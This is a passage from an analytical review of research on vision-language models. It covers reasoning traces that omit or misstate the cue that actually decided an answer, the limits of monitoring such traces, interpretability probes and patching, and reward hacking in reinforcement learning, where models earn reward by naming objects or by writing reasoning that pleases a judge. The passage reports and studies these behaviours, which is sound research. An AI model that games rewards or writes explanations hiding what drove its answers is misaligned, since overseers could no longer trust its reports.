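On the multiple-choice questions, Zhao and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the correct letter and how evenly it spread its probability over all the letters. False captions and false openings lowered the probability of the correct letter. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, a false opening pushed it close to zero but changed the spread only moderately, so these models had become confident in a wrong answer.

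Confidence on the unaltered question also only weakly predicted which answers a false caption would change. The spread had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. The probability of the correct letter did better, at 0.64 to 0.73, but using it requires already knowing the answer.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace. They call this faithfulness, but it is a weaker property than reporting what determined the answer. If a false caption misleads both the trace and the answer, the two will match even if the trace never mentions the caption.

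Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer matched its reasoning trace. It agreed with the majority of three human readers on 91.8% of 600 outputs, and most of its errors were false alarms. After a false opening, many correct answers contradicted their own traces. In one case, SpaceR continued a false opening by arguing that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, and then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". The models that lost the least accuracy had the most mismatches, so part of their resistance came from answers that did not follow the trace.

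Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewarding correct final answers. During training, accuracy rose but the trace and the answer generally agreed less often, even on ordinary questions. Adding true and false captions and openings to 40% of the training questions almost eliminated the harm from false captions, but did not stop the decline in agreement. Repeated runs of the same training sometimes differed more than runs with different data, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

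This is compatible with the higher acknowledgement rates that Balasubramanian and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, because a model can mention a hint and still give an answer that its trace does not support. The two studies also used mostly different models.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) lost less accuracy than the open models, and their answers matched their traces more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The comparison on false openings is not fair, though, because the researchers could not write directly into a closed model's trace and had to instruct the model to start with the false text.

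The closed models often flagged a conflict between the caption and the image, but did not resolve it consistently. Given a picture of one cat and its reflection with a caption that mentioned two cats, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the error and answered "one". Given a picture of four bananas with a caption that mentioned none, it followed the caption. Its trace had identified all four bananas and noted the contradiction, so a reader of the trace could have caught the mistake.

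### What silence shows

If a trace does not mention a cue, the cue may have had no effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave models false captions, most of the correct answers came with traces that described the image and ignored the caption. A trace that follows a false caption without mentioning it can look much the same, confidently describing things that are not in the picture. Models have also written detailed reports on X-rays they were never given. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to compare the answer with the model's answer to the unaltered question.

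A cue can also affect the answer before the reasoning trace begins. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, measured the probability of each answer at successive points in the traces of 18 models. The final answer was often already the most probable before the first step or within the first few steps. The later text may then be a justification of that answer that leaves out what caused it.

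This is not true of every trace. When the researchers cut traces short on MathVerse, the test of mathematics with diagrams, the accuracy of reasoning models rose steadily as they kept more of the text, so the written steps were helping those models reach the answer. On ScienceQA, which has easier, school-level science questions, accuracy was high from the start and the later steps added little. A trace is therefore more likely to contain the real reasons for an answer when the model needs the steps to find it.

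### What a mention shows

Mentioning a cue in an explanation also doesn't prove that the cue influenced the answer. Claude chose the wrong hinted option in 41 of the 51 cases where its explanation mentioned the hint, and in 39 of the 49 where the explanation didn't. Both rates are 80%, so the mentions didn't help predict whether Claude had followed the hint. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the background as a reason for its answer in 70% of its Waterbirds traces, but a misleading background lowered its accuracy by only 7 percentage points. It would probably have given the same answer from the bird alone in most of those photographs.

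Afolabi and colleagues tested stated reasons more directly by asking the models to quote the part of each medical question that supported each step, then blacking out one quotation at a time. The answer changed in only 10% to 12% of these tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the explanations often do not reflect how the models reached their answers.

The low figure often has a simpler explanation. A patient's history usually contains several signs of the same disease, so a doctor who used all of them could still reach the same diagnosis without one. Deleting a phrase can also leave the same information elsewhere in the history. The published example removes "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions the boy's repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections.

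They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but this compares rates for groups of very different sizes. Deletions corrected 31% of GPT-5's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its correct ones. GPT-5 had answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly before the deletions, so they corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6.

### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

A stated hint is more obvious than most cues that question writers leave by accident. Wrong hints changed 72% to 82% of each model's answers in the medical study, whereas lengthening the wrong options in Wang and colleagues' audit lowered GPT-5.4's score by less than 2 points. Switch rates from stated hints are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary shortcuts decide an answer.

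Acknowledgement rates measured with planted hints probably err in the other direction, overstating how often models admit to using naturally occurring cues. A hint is a sentence about the answer, so it is easy to cite. Option length and letter preferences are more like the thickness of a box, which the models almost never mentioned. Balepur and colleagues sorted traces by the strategy described in them, so they could have missed cues of this kind. Waterbirds is an exception, because its cue occurs naturally and most traces still mention it. Acknowledgement seems to depend more on whether a cue looks like a respectable reason than on whether somebody planted it.

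Traces are most worth reading when they reveal something that could have been left out. One trace from the CV-Bench experiment includes reasoning that the hint was wrong, followed by a statement that the model would follow it anyway. Together with a changed answer, this is good evidence that the model followed the hint. Contradictions can also be revealing. Another trace describes a refrigerator as looking smaller and farther away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, even if the trace never mentioned the cue. They were less common with image cues, which models also seldom acknowledge.

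Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they planted misleading text hints in questions about diagrams. Reasoning models referred to the hints more openly than instruction-tuned models did, but their long, fluent traces could also appear to follow the diagram when the answer came from the hint. The instruction-tuned models' shorter traces more often exposed a conflict with the image.

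So a trace that mentions the hint can give a reader reason to reject the answer, but the absence of any mention is a much weaker reason to accept it. In the example with 100 questions, someone who checked every trace for the hint would catch 9 of the 45 answers that changed and accept the other 36.

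## Where the bias arises inside the model

When a trace leaves out the cue that decided an answer, researchers can look for the cue's effect in the model's internal activity. A language model processes its input in layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The list at the last token of the prompt determines how the reply begins. In a multimodal model, a vision encoder first turns the image into the same kind of tokens, which the language part processes along with the words.

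A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal activations to predict a fact, such as whether a ball is to the left of a cube. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching copies the activations at one point in a model from one run into another. If the answer changes, the activations at that point can influence it, which a probe can't show. The error may still have begun earlier, because the copied activations could contain the result of a previous step.

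A knockout sets some of the numbers inside the model to zero. If an error then disappears, the zeroed part probably contributed to it, unless zeroing a random part of the same size works just as well.

### Left, right and behind

In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all three tools on one kind of error. They generated pictures of two objects, such as a red sphere and a blue cube, and asked where one was relative to the other. In their main example, a model correctly chooses between "left" and "right" whichever is listed first. When "behind" is added to the list, the model picks it in all six orderings of the options. They call this tendency to favor certain direction words spatial lexical bias.

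They tested nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 2,000 pictures. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly in every order of the options, which means 2 orders for two options, 6 for three and 24 for four.

Strict scores fall as the number of options grows, even if the model favors no particular word. If a model had an independent 95% chance of being right in each order, it would score 90% with two options, 74% with three and 29% with four.

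To find clear failures, Ma and colleagues looked at all 648 combinations of model, picture set, correct direction, wrong direction and added direction. They kept the 55 cases where the model scored 100% with two options and lost at least 80 points when a third direction was added. These cases came from seven models. The largest drops in the other two models were 57.0 and 76.8 points.

They then replaced the added direction with "quartz", "violin" or "lantern". The direction words had lowered accuracy by an average of 97.8 points in the 55 cases, while the unrelated words lowered it by 16.7. Both tests used six orders, so strict scoring alone can't explain the difference. Models chose the added word in 97.7% of their errors when it was a direction and in 1.3% when it was unrelated.

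### What the 97.8 points measure

The drop of 97.8 points comes from extreme cases, because Ma and colleagues required a drop of at least 80 points and kept about 8% of the combinations. They did not select combinations by the effect of unrelated words. Each case uses 500 pictures, so the large drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are not typical of spatial questions.

Strict scoring also makes the failures look more complete than they are. The table shows how often models answered individual prompts incorrectly in the 55 cases, for each position of the added option.

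| Place of the added option | Errors with an added direction (%) | Errors with an unrelated word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72.0 | 4.1 |
| Second | 30.9 | 4.1 |
| Third | 24.3 | 0.9 |

On average, the models were wrong on about 42% of prompts with an added direction, so they could have failed in all six orders on at most about 42% of the pictures. The errors seem to come from an attraction to the added word combined with a preference for the first option or the letter A. Unrelated words in the same places caused errors on only about 3% of prompts, so the choice of word matters a great deal.

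The unrelated words do not rule out the possibility that the model misjudges depth. A model can discard "violin" without looking at the picture, because the word does not answer a question about where something is. The choice between "left" and "right" does not test whether the model can rule out "behind" either. A model that judges depth badly could answer the two-option question correctly and then choose "behind" because it misread the scene.

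### Reading the correct direction

To check whether the models had lost the correct direction, Ma and colleagues trained a probe for each of the seven models on its activity at the last token of 800 prompts it had answered correctly. They tested the probes on 7,443 prompts that used other scenes and on which the models had chosen the added direction. At the best layer of each model, the probes identified the correct direction with an average accuracy of 0.998, compared with 0.25 by chance.

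When they repeated the training and test with blank images, accuracy was 0.137. It may have fallen below chance because activity without an image mostly reflects the words a model favours, and in these prompts the model had favoured a wrong one. The blank-image probes did give the added direction a higher probability than the correct one.

The probes rule out the simplest explanation, that the extra option makes the model lose the visual information, but they don't show that the model had concluded "left" before it answered "behind". The scenes contain a few objects with fixed colours, and the probes already exceeded 0.92 at the first layer. A probe may need only the rough positions of the coloured shapes, since it learns from its training examples which positions go with "left".

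### Copying and silencing activity

In the patching experiment, Ma and colleagues compared two-option prompts that a model answered correctly with matching three-option prompts that it got wrong. At each layer, they copied the activity at the last token from one run to the other. Copying from the two-option run corrected every answer from about 60% of the way through the network, on average. Copying in the opposite direction began to make correct answers wrong at about 64%.

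Near the end of the network, the activity at the last token almost fully determines the answer, so copying it there is bound to transfer the answer. Copying it early does not transfer the answer, which is the more informative result. The later layers probably still use the option words at their own positions and bring the wrong answer back.

The depth at which patching works also depends on which tokens' activity the experimenter replaces. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) had models pick items from a grid of cards to meet a budget and other conditions. They altered a card outside the solution to make it tempting, and studied cases where this caused an error. Replacing the activity at every prompt token with activity from the unaltered prompt corrected 96% of these errors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B at the first layer and 3% at the 28th of 36. This pattern is nearly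 the reverse of Ma and colleagues' result. The high rate at the first layer is expected, since replacing everything there is much like giving the model the unaltered prompt. Activity from an unrelated prompt that the model had answered correctly fixed none of the errors at the first layer, so the correction depended on the content of the matching prompt.

For the knockout, Ma and colleagues compared the model's activity at the added option when that option was a direction and when it was an unrelated word. They then set the numbers that differed most between the two cases to zero. In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 of the 896 numbers at layer 5 raised accuracy on the selected prompts from zero to above 80%, and zeroing random sets of the same size had less effect. After layer 13 of 24, even zeroing all of them did not help. By then the word's influence had probably spread to other tokens, which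 fits the depth at which patching the last token began to work.

Some of this repair is unsurprising, because silencing enough activity at "behind" is close to deleting the word from the list, and the researchers had chosen prompts that the models answered correctly with an unrelated word in its place. The small number of components involved is more interesting, but it doesn't hold for every model. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 1,500 of 4,096 numbers to reach 80%, and Qwen3-VL-8B never reached it.

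### Retraining the language part

Ma and colleagues then tried to repair the models with direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here the answers are single letters, one correct and one wrong. The method compares how strongly the model favours the correct letter before and after training:

gap = log p(correct letter) − log p(wrong letter)

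loss = −log σ(0.2 × (gap in the trained model − gap in the original model))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two gaps are equal, and drops to 0.31 once training has widened the gap by 5.

The training changed only a small set of added weights in the language part and left the vision encoder unchanged. All the pictures showed the same two objects, a torus and a pyramid. The 81,600 pairs were balanced so that each direction and each letter was correct as often as it was wrong, so a general preference for "left" or A would not lower the loss.

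On the 55 selected cases, average strict accuracy with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, and accuracy with two options stayed at 99.9%. The researchers also tested the models on three public datasets with four options. The table shows strict accuracy (%) before and after training for five of the nine models.

| Model | WhatsUp | SpatialMQA-Direct | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.4 → 56.0 | 2.6 → 18.8 | 8.9 → 16.6 |
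| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 16.2 → 84.2 | 15.6 → 48.2 | 9.4 → 29.5 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 39.2 → 73.4 | 25.0 → 28.6 | 13.7 → 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.6 → 90.7 | 61.9 → 66.0 | 34.6 → 43.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.8 → 88.7 | 71.4 → 76.0 | 38.1 → 42.6 |

The paper highlights its largest gains on the three datasets, 68.0, 32.6 and 20.1 points, all from LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. The average gain on VSR was 8.3 points, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained less than 5 points on each dataset.

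Because the vision encoder did not change, the gains show that the image tokens already contained more useful information than the models had been using. An attraction to direction words may not have been the main fault, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's strict accuracy on the sphere and cube pictures also rose from 21.3% to 93.8% with only two options, when there was no added direction to attract it. Training on many orders of the options probably reduced its position preference as well, much as Xue and colleagues' training did for text. The language part also processes the image tokens, so it may have become better at extracting information from them. Training a model in the same way on questions about colour would help separate these effects.

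The results may not carry over to stronger models, because even within this group the stronger ones often gained less. When Wang and colleagues edited spatial wording in medical options, GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by only half a point.

### Probes for mirage answers

A probe might also detect answers that only appear to rest on the image. *Mirage Probes* tests this on models that do receive the image, comparing each reply with the model's reply to the same question without the image. The study labels a reply "mirage-like" if both replies give the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or pointed out that the image was missing. It excludes all other cases.

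The main training data are pairs of replies to two paraphrases of a question about the same image, where one reply is mirage-like and the other is not. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two probes on the residual stream, where chance is 50%. The ordinary probe uses activity from the run with the image, and the difference probe uses the change in activity between the runs with and without it. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only the words of the replies.

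| Model and benchmark | Training examples available | Ordinary probe | Difference probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 98 | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 18 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

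The ordinary probe beats the word classifier by 13 points on VQA-RAD for both models, but by only 1 to 3 points in two of the other rows. The paper concludes with high confidence that the probes detect more than wording. That confidence is reasonable for VQA-RAD but too strong for the other results.

The difference probe is far more accurate, but it needs a second run without the image. Someone who has made that run can check whether the second reply gives the same answer or says that the image is missing. The probe's labels come from the same comparison, so the probe adds little.

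The ordinary probe would be more useful because it needs only the reply in question, but it makes too many errors to be relied on to certify an answer. On VQA-RAD, 2,969 of the labelled examples were mirage-like and 239 were not. If a probe is right 72% of the time on each group, it will miss about 831 mirage-like replies and correctly pass about 172 others, so only 17% of the replies it passes will be non-mirage-like. Because the label is indirect, a reply labelled mirage-like may still rest on the image, if the image happens to show what the model would have guessed from the text.

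The paper also suggests that in some mirages the model answers from the text alone, while in others it forms an internal picture of something that isn't there. As evidence, it measures how much the question changes the log probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the question raised it by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, making the correct answer about three times as likely, but lowered it by an average of 0.41 on VQA-RAD. This shows that the benchmarks differ in how much their text helps, but not that the model forms an internal picture. Training probes only on questions that seemed to need the image did not make mirages easier to detect, which counts against the idea. The paper presents it as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with patching or similar experiments.

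### Failing to see or failing to use

A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it never encoded the relevant detail, or because it encoded the detail but didn't use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each failure is on questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. Their probe checks whether the image tokens covering the object support its name and the correct description, such as "red", more strongly than the alternatives. It found such evidence in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

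Because the probe can find evidence that isn't there, the researchers also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the model saw the detail but failed to use it. They covered the object with noise and measured how often the probe found nothing. They assume that it finds nothing at least this often when the model has truly missed the detail. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the original errors, and the published bound implies that it found nothing about 69% of the time with noise. Failures to see can therefore make up at most 0.156 ÷ 0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors. At least 77.5% are then failures to use the detail, and the same calculation gives 61.0% for Qwen.

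These figures count a failure to find the object as a failure to use it, because the researchers give the probe the object's location, while the model must find it alone. Increasing the models' attention to the right place corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The gap supports the researchers' distinction, but most of the errors remained.

Counting errors are split more evenly between cases where the correct answer can be read from the model's middle layers and cases where it can't. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models on pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. Among errors where the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a probe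 on the last token gave the true count a probability above 50% in at least one middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In the remaining cases, the true count may never have reached that token in a form the probe could read.

In the 3B model, Zhou and colleagues also copied the last token's activity from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary one. This hardly affected the answer when they copied activity from layers before the last third of the network, even though the count was often readable in those layers. Like Ma and colleagues, they replaced the activity of only one token, so the result does not rule out an effect from the image tokens in earlier layers.

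Some errors fit neither description. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four models for facts about things in pictures, such as where a moth is native. The models failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In 13% to 21%, they recognised it but answered correctly only when the question named it, which suggests a failure to use what they had recognised. In 37% to 64%, the largest group in most tests, they recognised the subject but answered wrongly even when given its name, probably because they had not learned the fact.

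A model can also read every detail correctly but fail to combine them. In Dai and colleagues' card task, Gemma-3-27B read all the facts correctly from single cards, but chose a valid set from a grid of eight only 19.75% of the time. Given the same facts as text, it succeeded 33.50% of the time, so most of its difficulty had little to do with vision.

For simple colours and directions, the evidence better supports a failure to use the image than a failure to perceive it. Counting and recognising unfamiliar things also involve failures of perception. All of this evidence comes from open models, because probing and patching require access to a model's internal activity, and none of these models has more than 32 billion parameters.

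## What training on correct answers teaches

A model that fails to use visual information it already has might learn to do so with more training, depending on what the training rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores only the final answer, though some developers also reward correct formatting.

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, the check scores each one, and GRPO compares each score with those of the whole group:

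advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative advantage. GRPO limits how far a probability can move in one step and penalises the model for drifting far from its original version.

Suppose a model answers the X-ray question, whose correct answer is B, five times.

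| How the model chose | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the line at the lung's edge | B | 1 | 0.82 |
| Picked the longest option | B | 1 | 0.82 |
| Guessed | B | 1 | 0.82 |
| Examined the film but misjudged the heart's size | C | 0 | −1.22 |
| Guessed | A | 0 | −1.22 |

The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. All three correct answers have the same advantage, so training reinforces picking the longest option as strongly as finding the line. It also discourages the fourth answer, even though the model examined the film.

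Lucky guesses matter less in the long run, because over many questions most guesses are wrong. But training keeps rewarding the use of a cue that works throughout the data. In the earlier example, a model that could read 40% of X-rays raised its score from 55% to 67% by choosing the longest option for the rest instead of guessing at random. To reach 67% while still guessing, it would have to read 56% of the X-rays correctly, which is probably much harder to learn.

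In GRPO, a model learns nothing about correctness from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because each answer's reward then equals the group average. If the model is right with probability p, a group of five answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This is 94% when p is 0.5, 23% when p is 0.95 and 1.5% when p is 0.003. Very easy and very hard questions are therefore of little use for training.

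### Training without images

Ye and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of this training comes from images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on 1,288 geometry problems. In separate runs, each problem came with its diagram, a written description of the diagram, a plain gray canvas or no image. Before training, the model's accuracy on 601 other problems was 0.175 with the diagrams. The table shows the average gain over three runs.

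| Provided in training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 0.238 | 0.036 |
| Written description | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| No image | 0.137 | 0.044 |
| Gray canvas | 0.125 | 0.032 |

Training without visual information produced more than half of the full gain. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training with gray canvases produced 0.78 of the full gain (95% interval 0.64 to 0.92).

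Training helped the models when they could see a diagram but very little when they couldn't, so they had not simply learned to answer from the text. They may have become better at geometry, or at giving answers in a form the check accepts. Format can't be the whole explanation, because on the 497 problems where the untrained model had already given a readable answer, training without visual information still produced about half of the full gain.

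To find out which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues used the pairs of plots described earlier, where a model must answer correctly for both plots. When an arrow marked the relevant point, accuracy rose by 0.143 after training with diagrams and by 0.138 after training with gray canvases. When the model had to find the point from its name, accuracy rose by 0.018 after training with diagrams and fell by 0.028 after training with gray canvases. A model can therefore score higher on a benchmark after training with images without getting much better at finding things in them.

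### When a visual skill declines

Longer training can weaken a visual skill while the benchmark score rises. In two further runs, Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps, always with the diagrams. Its accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 0.175 to 0.436 in one run and 0.453 in the other. On the plots with a named point, its accuracy rose slightly from 0.455, then fell to 0.407 and 0.413. They call this loss "grounding corrosion".

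A steady benchmark score can hide such changes. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the model gained only three correct answers overall, but its answers to 137 of the 601 problems changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Besides being longer, these runs differed from the shorter ones in training the vision encoder, using an unfiltered set of problems and rewarding format, so they don't establish that the length of training caused the loss. The larger model improved by 0.035 on the same plots after 100 steps with diagrams, so the loss isn't inevitable.

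The three small models trained on gray canvases each failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, mostly the same ones. All three were wrong on 40 individual plots, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. At least one model trained with diagrams repeated 29 of these answers, so the errors can't come from the training images. The 39 answers included 11 different values, so a preference for one number can't explain them.

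### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues propose choosing training questions by a rule they call visual resolvability. A question should be impossible to answer reliably without the image, so that text shortcuts earn no reward. The model should also be able to answer it some of the time, so that a group of answers includes both right and wrong ones.

They followed this rule with computer-generated plots of labelled points. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first plot, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer is 6. The question is the same for both plots and never mentions K8, so the model must find the lowest point and read its position. In other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest, or the plot changes but the answer doesn't.

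The training set had 2,880 prompts about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate and half asked which point fitted the description. Without the plots, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right in 0.3% of attempts. For 93% of the prompts, the model was right more often with the plot than without it, but not on every attempt.

The training used standard GRPO, with half of the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. The vision encoder stayed fixed, as it did in Ma and colleagues' preference training, so any improvement had to come from how the language model used the same image tokens.

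The test used new plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training. Accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 training steps and to 0.875 after 100. Accuracy dropped to zero when gray canvases replaced the test plots. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on the denser test plots kept rising until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost part of the gain.

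Training on gray canvases instead of the plots produced almost no gain in any of four runs. This is a weak control, though, because a model that isn't shown the plots is almost never right, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

A better control kept the plots and added captions that a larger model had written without seeing the questions. These captions often revealed the answer. For plots with eight points, the untrained model scored 0.570 from the captions alone and 0.585 from the plots. With the captions added, the model received about as much reward during training as before, but its gain in target-finding after 30 steps fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.323 to 0.120. This is good evidence that an easier way to answer from the text can hinder a model from learning a visual skill, even when every training prompt includes the image.

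The skill carried over to a separate set of coordinate plots, where accuracy on pairs rose from 0.768 to 0.948. Accuracy changed little, by at most 0.053, on questions about tables and about plots in other formats. The table questions had almost no room for improvement, but the plot questions had room. Ye and colleagues have not yet applied the rule to natural images.

Training only on the constructed plots also lowered the model's accuracy on 4,239 ordinary image questions from 0.509 to 0.419, whereas the same amount of training on ordinary questions raised it to 0.548. When a third of the training data were constructed plots, accuracy on the ordinary questions was 0.519 and the model kept over 80% of the gain in target-finding. This mixture therefore prevented the loss but produced only a small part of the improvement from ordinary training. Each mixture had only one training run.

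### Removing questions that text can answer

Constructing questions like these requires a program with access to every fact in the picture. Filtering an existing training set is easier, and *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about videos.

They first gave 17 models the questions and options from three video benchmarks without the videos. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models, in per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a text-only model.

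| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.0 | 26.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 29.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40% to 60% of the questions, but this includes lucky guesses. The share corrected for guessing is 31% to 47% for GPT-5, depending on the benchmark, and 44% to 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is still high, although some of it reflects subject knowledge, which VideoMMMU and MMVU are partly meant to test.

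The same problem affects training data. Given only the text, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30.9% of the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K, a popular training set of video and image questions. Zhang and colleagues removed those questions and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the three benchmarks for different numbers of frames per video.

| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
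|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Video-R1, trained on all the questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Trained on the filtered questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

The paper highlights the 6.2-point difference between the last two models at 64 frames. But Video-R1 is an existing model whose developers gave it supervised training before reinforcement learning, and it scored below the model it started from. Supervised training may explain much of that loss, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMVU with 16 frames fell from 60.5% to 51.3% after supervised training alone.

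The gain over the original model, 2.2 to 2.4 points, is a safer estimate of what the new training achieved, but it combines the benefits of reinforcement learning and the filter. To separate them, an experimenter would need to run the same training method once on all the questions and once on a random 69.1% of them.

Stricter filtering did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues also combined the results of three models to remove more questions. The version that kept 61.1% of the questions raised the average score by 0.2 points with 16 frames and 0.4 with 32. The version that kept 56.2% lowered it by 1.1 points with 16 frames and 0.3 with 32.

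### Rewarding visual evidence

Developers can also leave the questions as they are and reward more than the final answer. This risks reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without making the model better at the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards by training Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless requests about images and refuse dangerous ones.

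The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused and whether the request was labelled harmless, dangerous or ambiguous. It gave more points for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it, whatever the image contained. A second reward added points for using words from a reference answer. A third also gave points for words on a list of things visible in the image and deducted them for words in neither the list nor the reference answer.

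The reward hacking rate is the percentage of the trained models' replies that a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as hacking, for example because they refused a harmless request or ignored the image. The table gives this rate for four model sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Reward | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus words from the reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
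| Plus words for visible things | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

At every size, checking for words from the reference answer helped, but adding the check for visual evidence made results worse. A model can earn the evidence points by naming objects without making a true statement about them. On the X-ray question, for example, a reply could mention the lungs, the ribs and a line but still give the wrong diagnosis.

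The increases from the evidence check were small, about 7 to 11 replies in a test set of 320, so the result for any one size could be chance. The four increases together are stronger evidence of harm, but still modest.

The reward hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a model, rather than a keyword check, judged the visual evidence. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence rewards help only when the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the checker, because they tested the keyword check on safety requests and the model judge on questions about charts. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also rewarded visual evidence during training and made the final assessment, so the trained model may have learned to give answers that this particular judge scores highly.

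They also argue that training created new failures. Their evidence is the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among replies that earned more reward than the model's reply to the same request before reinforcement learning. In several settings, this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so the extra reward went disproportionately to bad replies. But the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier reply was also bad, so it can't show that those failures were new.

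### Ranking the correct answers

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) keeps the reward for a correct answer but adjusts it according to the quality of the reasoning. For each question, a judge model reads all the correct replies together and ranks them, with ties allowed. A reply gets one point for each correct reply ranked below it and half a point for each tie. Dividing its points by the number of other correct replies gives a score from 0 to 1. The method subtracts the average score from each reply's score and adds the difference to the ordinary reward of 1.

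In the five-answer example, the judge might put the reply that found the line in first place and tie the other two correct replies for second. Their scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 0.5. Their rewards become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, while the two wrong replies stay at 0. The best reply's advantage rises from 0.82 to 1.60, and that of the other two correct replies falls to 0.27. Training still reinforces picking the longest option, but much less than finding the line.

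This works only if the trace shows how the model chose. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, takes only text as input, so it can't check the reasoning against the image. If a model picked answer B because of its length but then convincingly described a line at the lung's edge, the judge could rank that reply first. The ranking therefore rewards reasoning that looks sound, whether or not it is based on the image.

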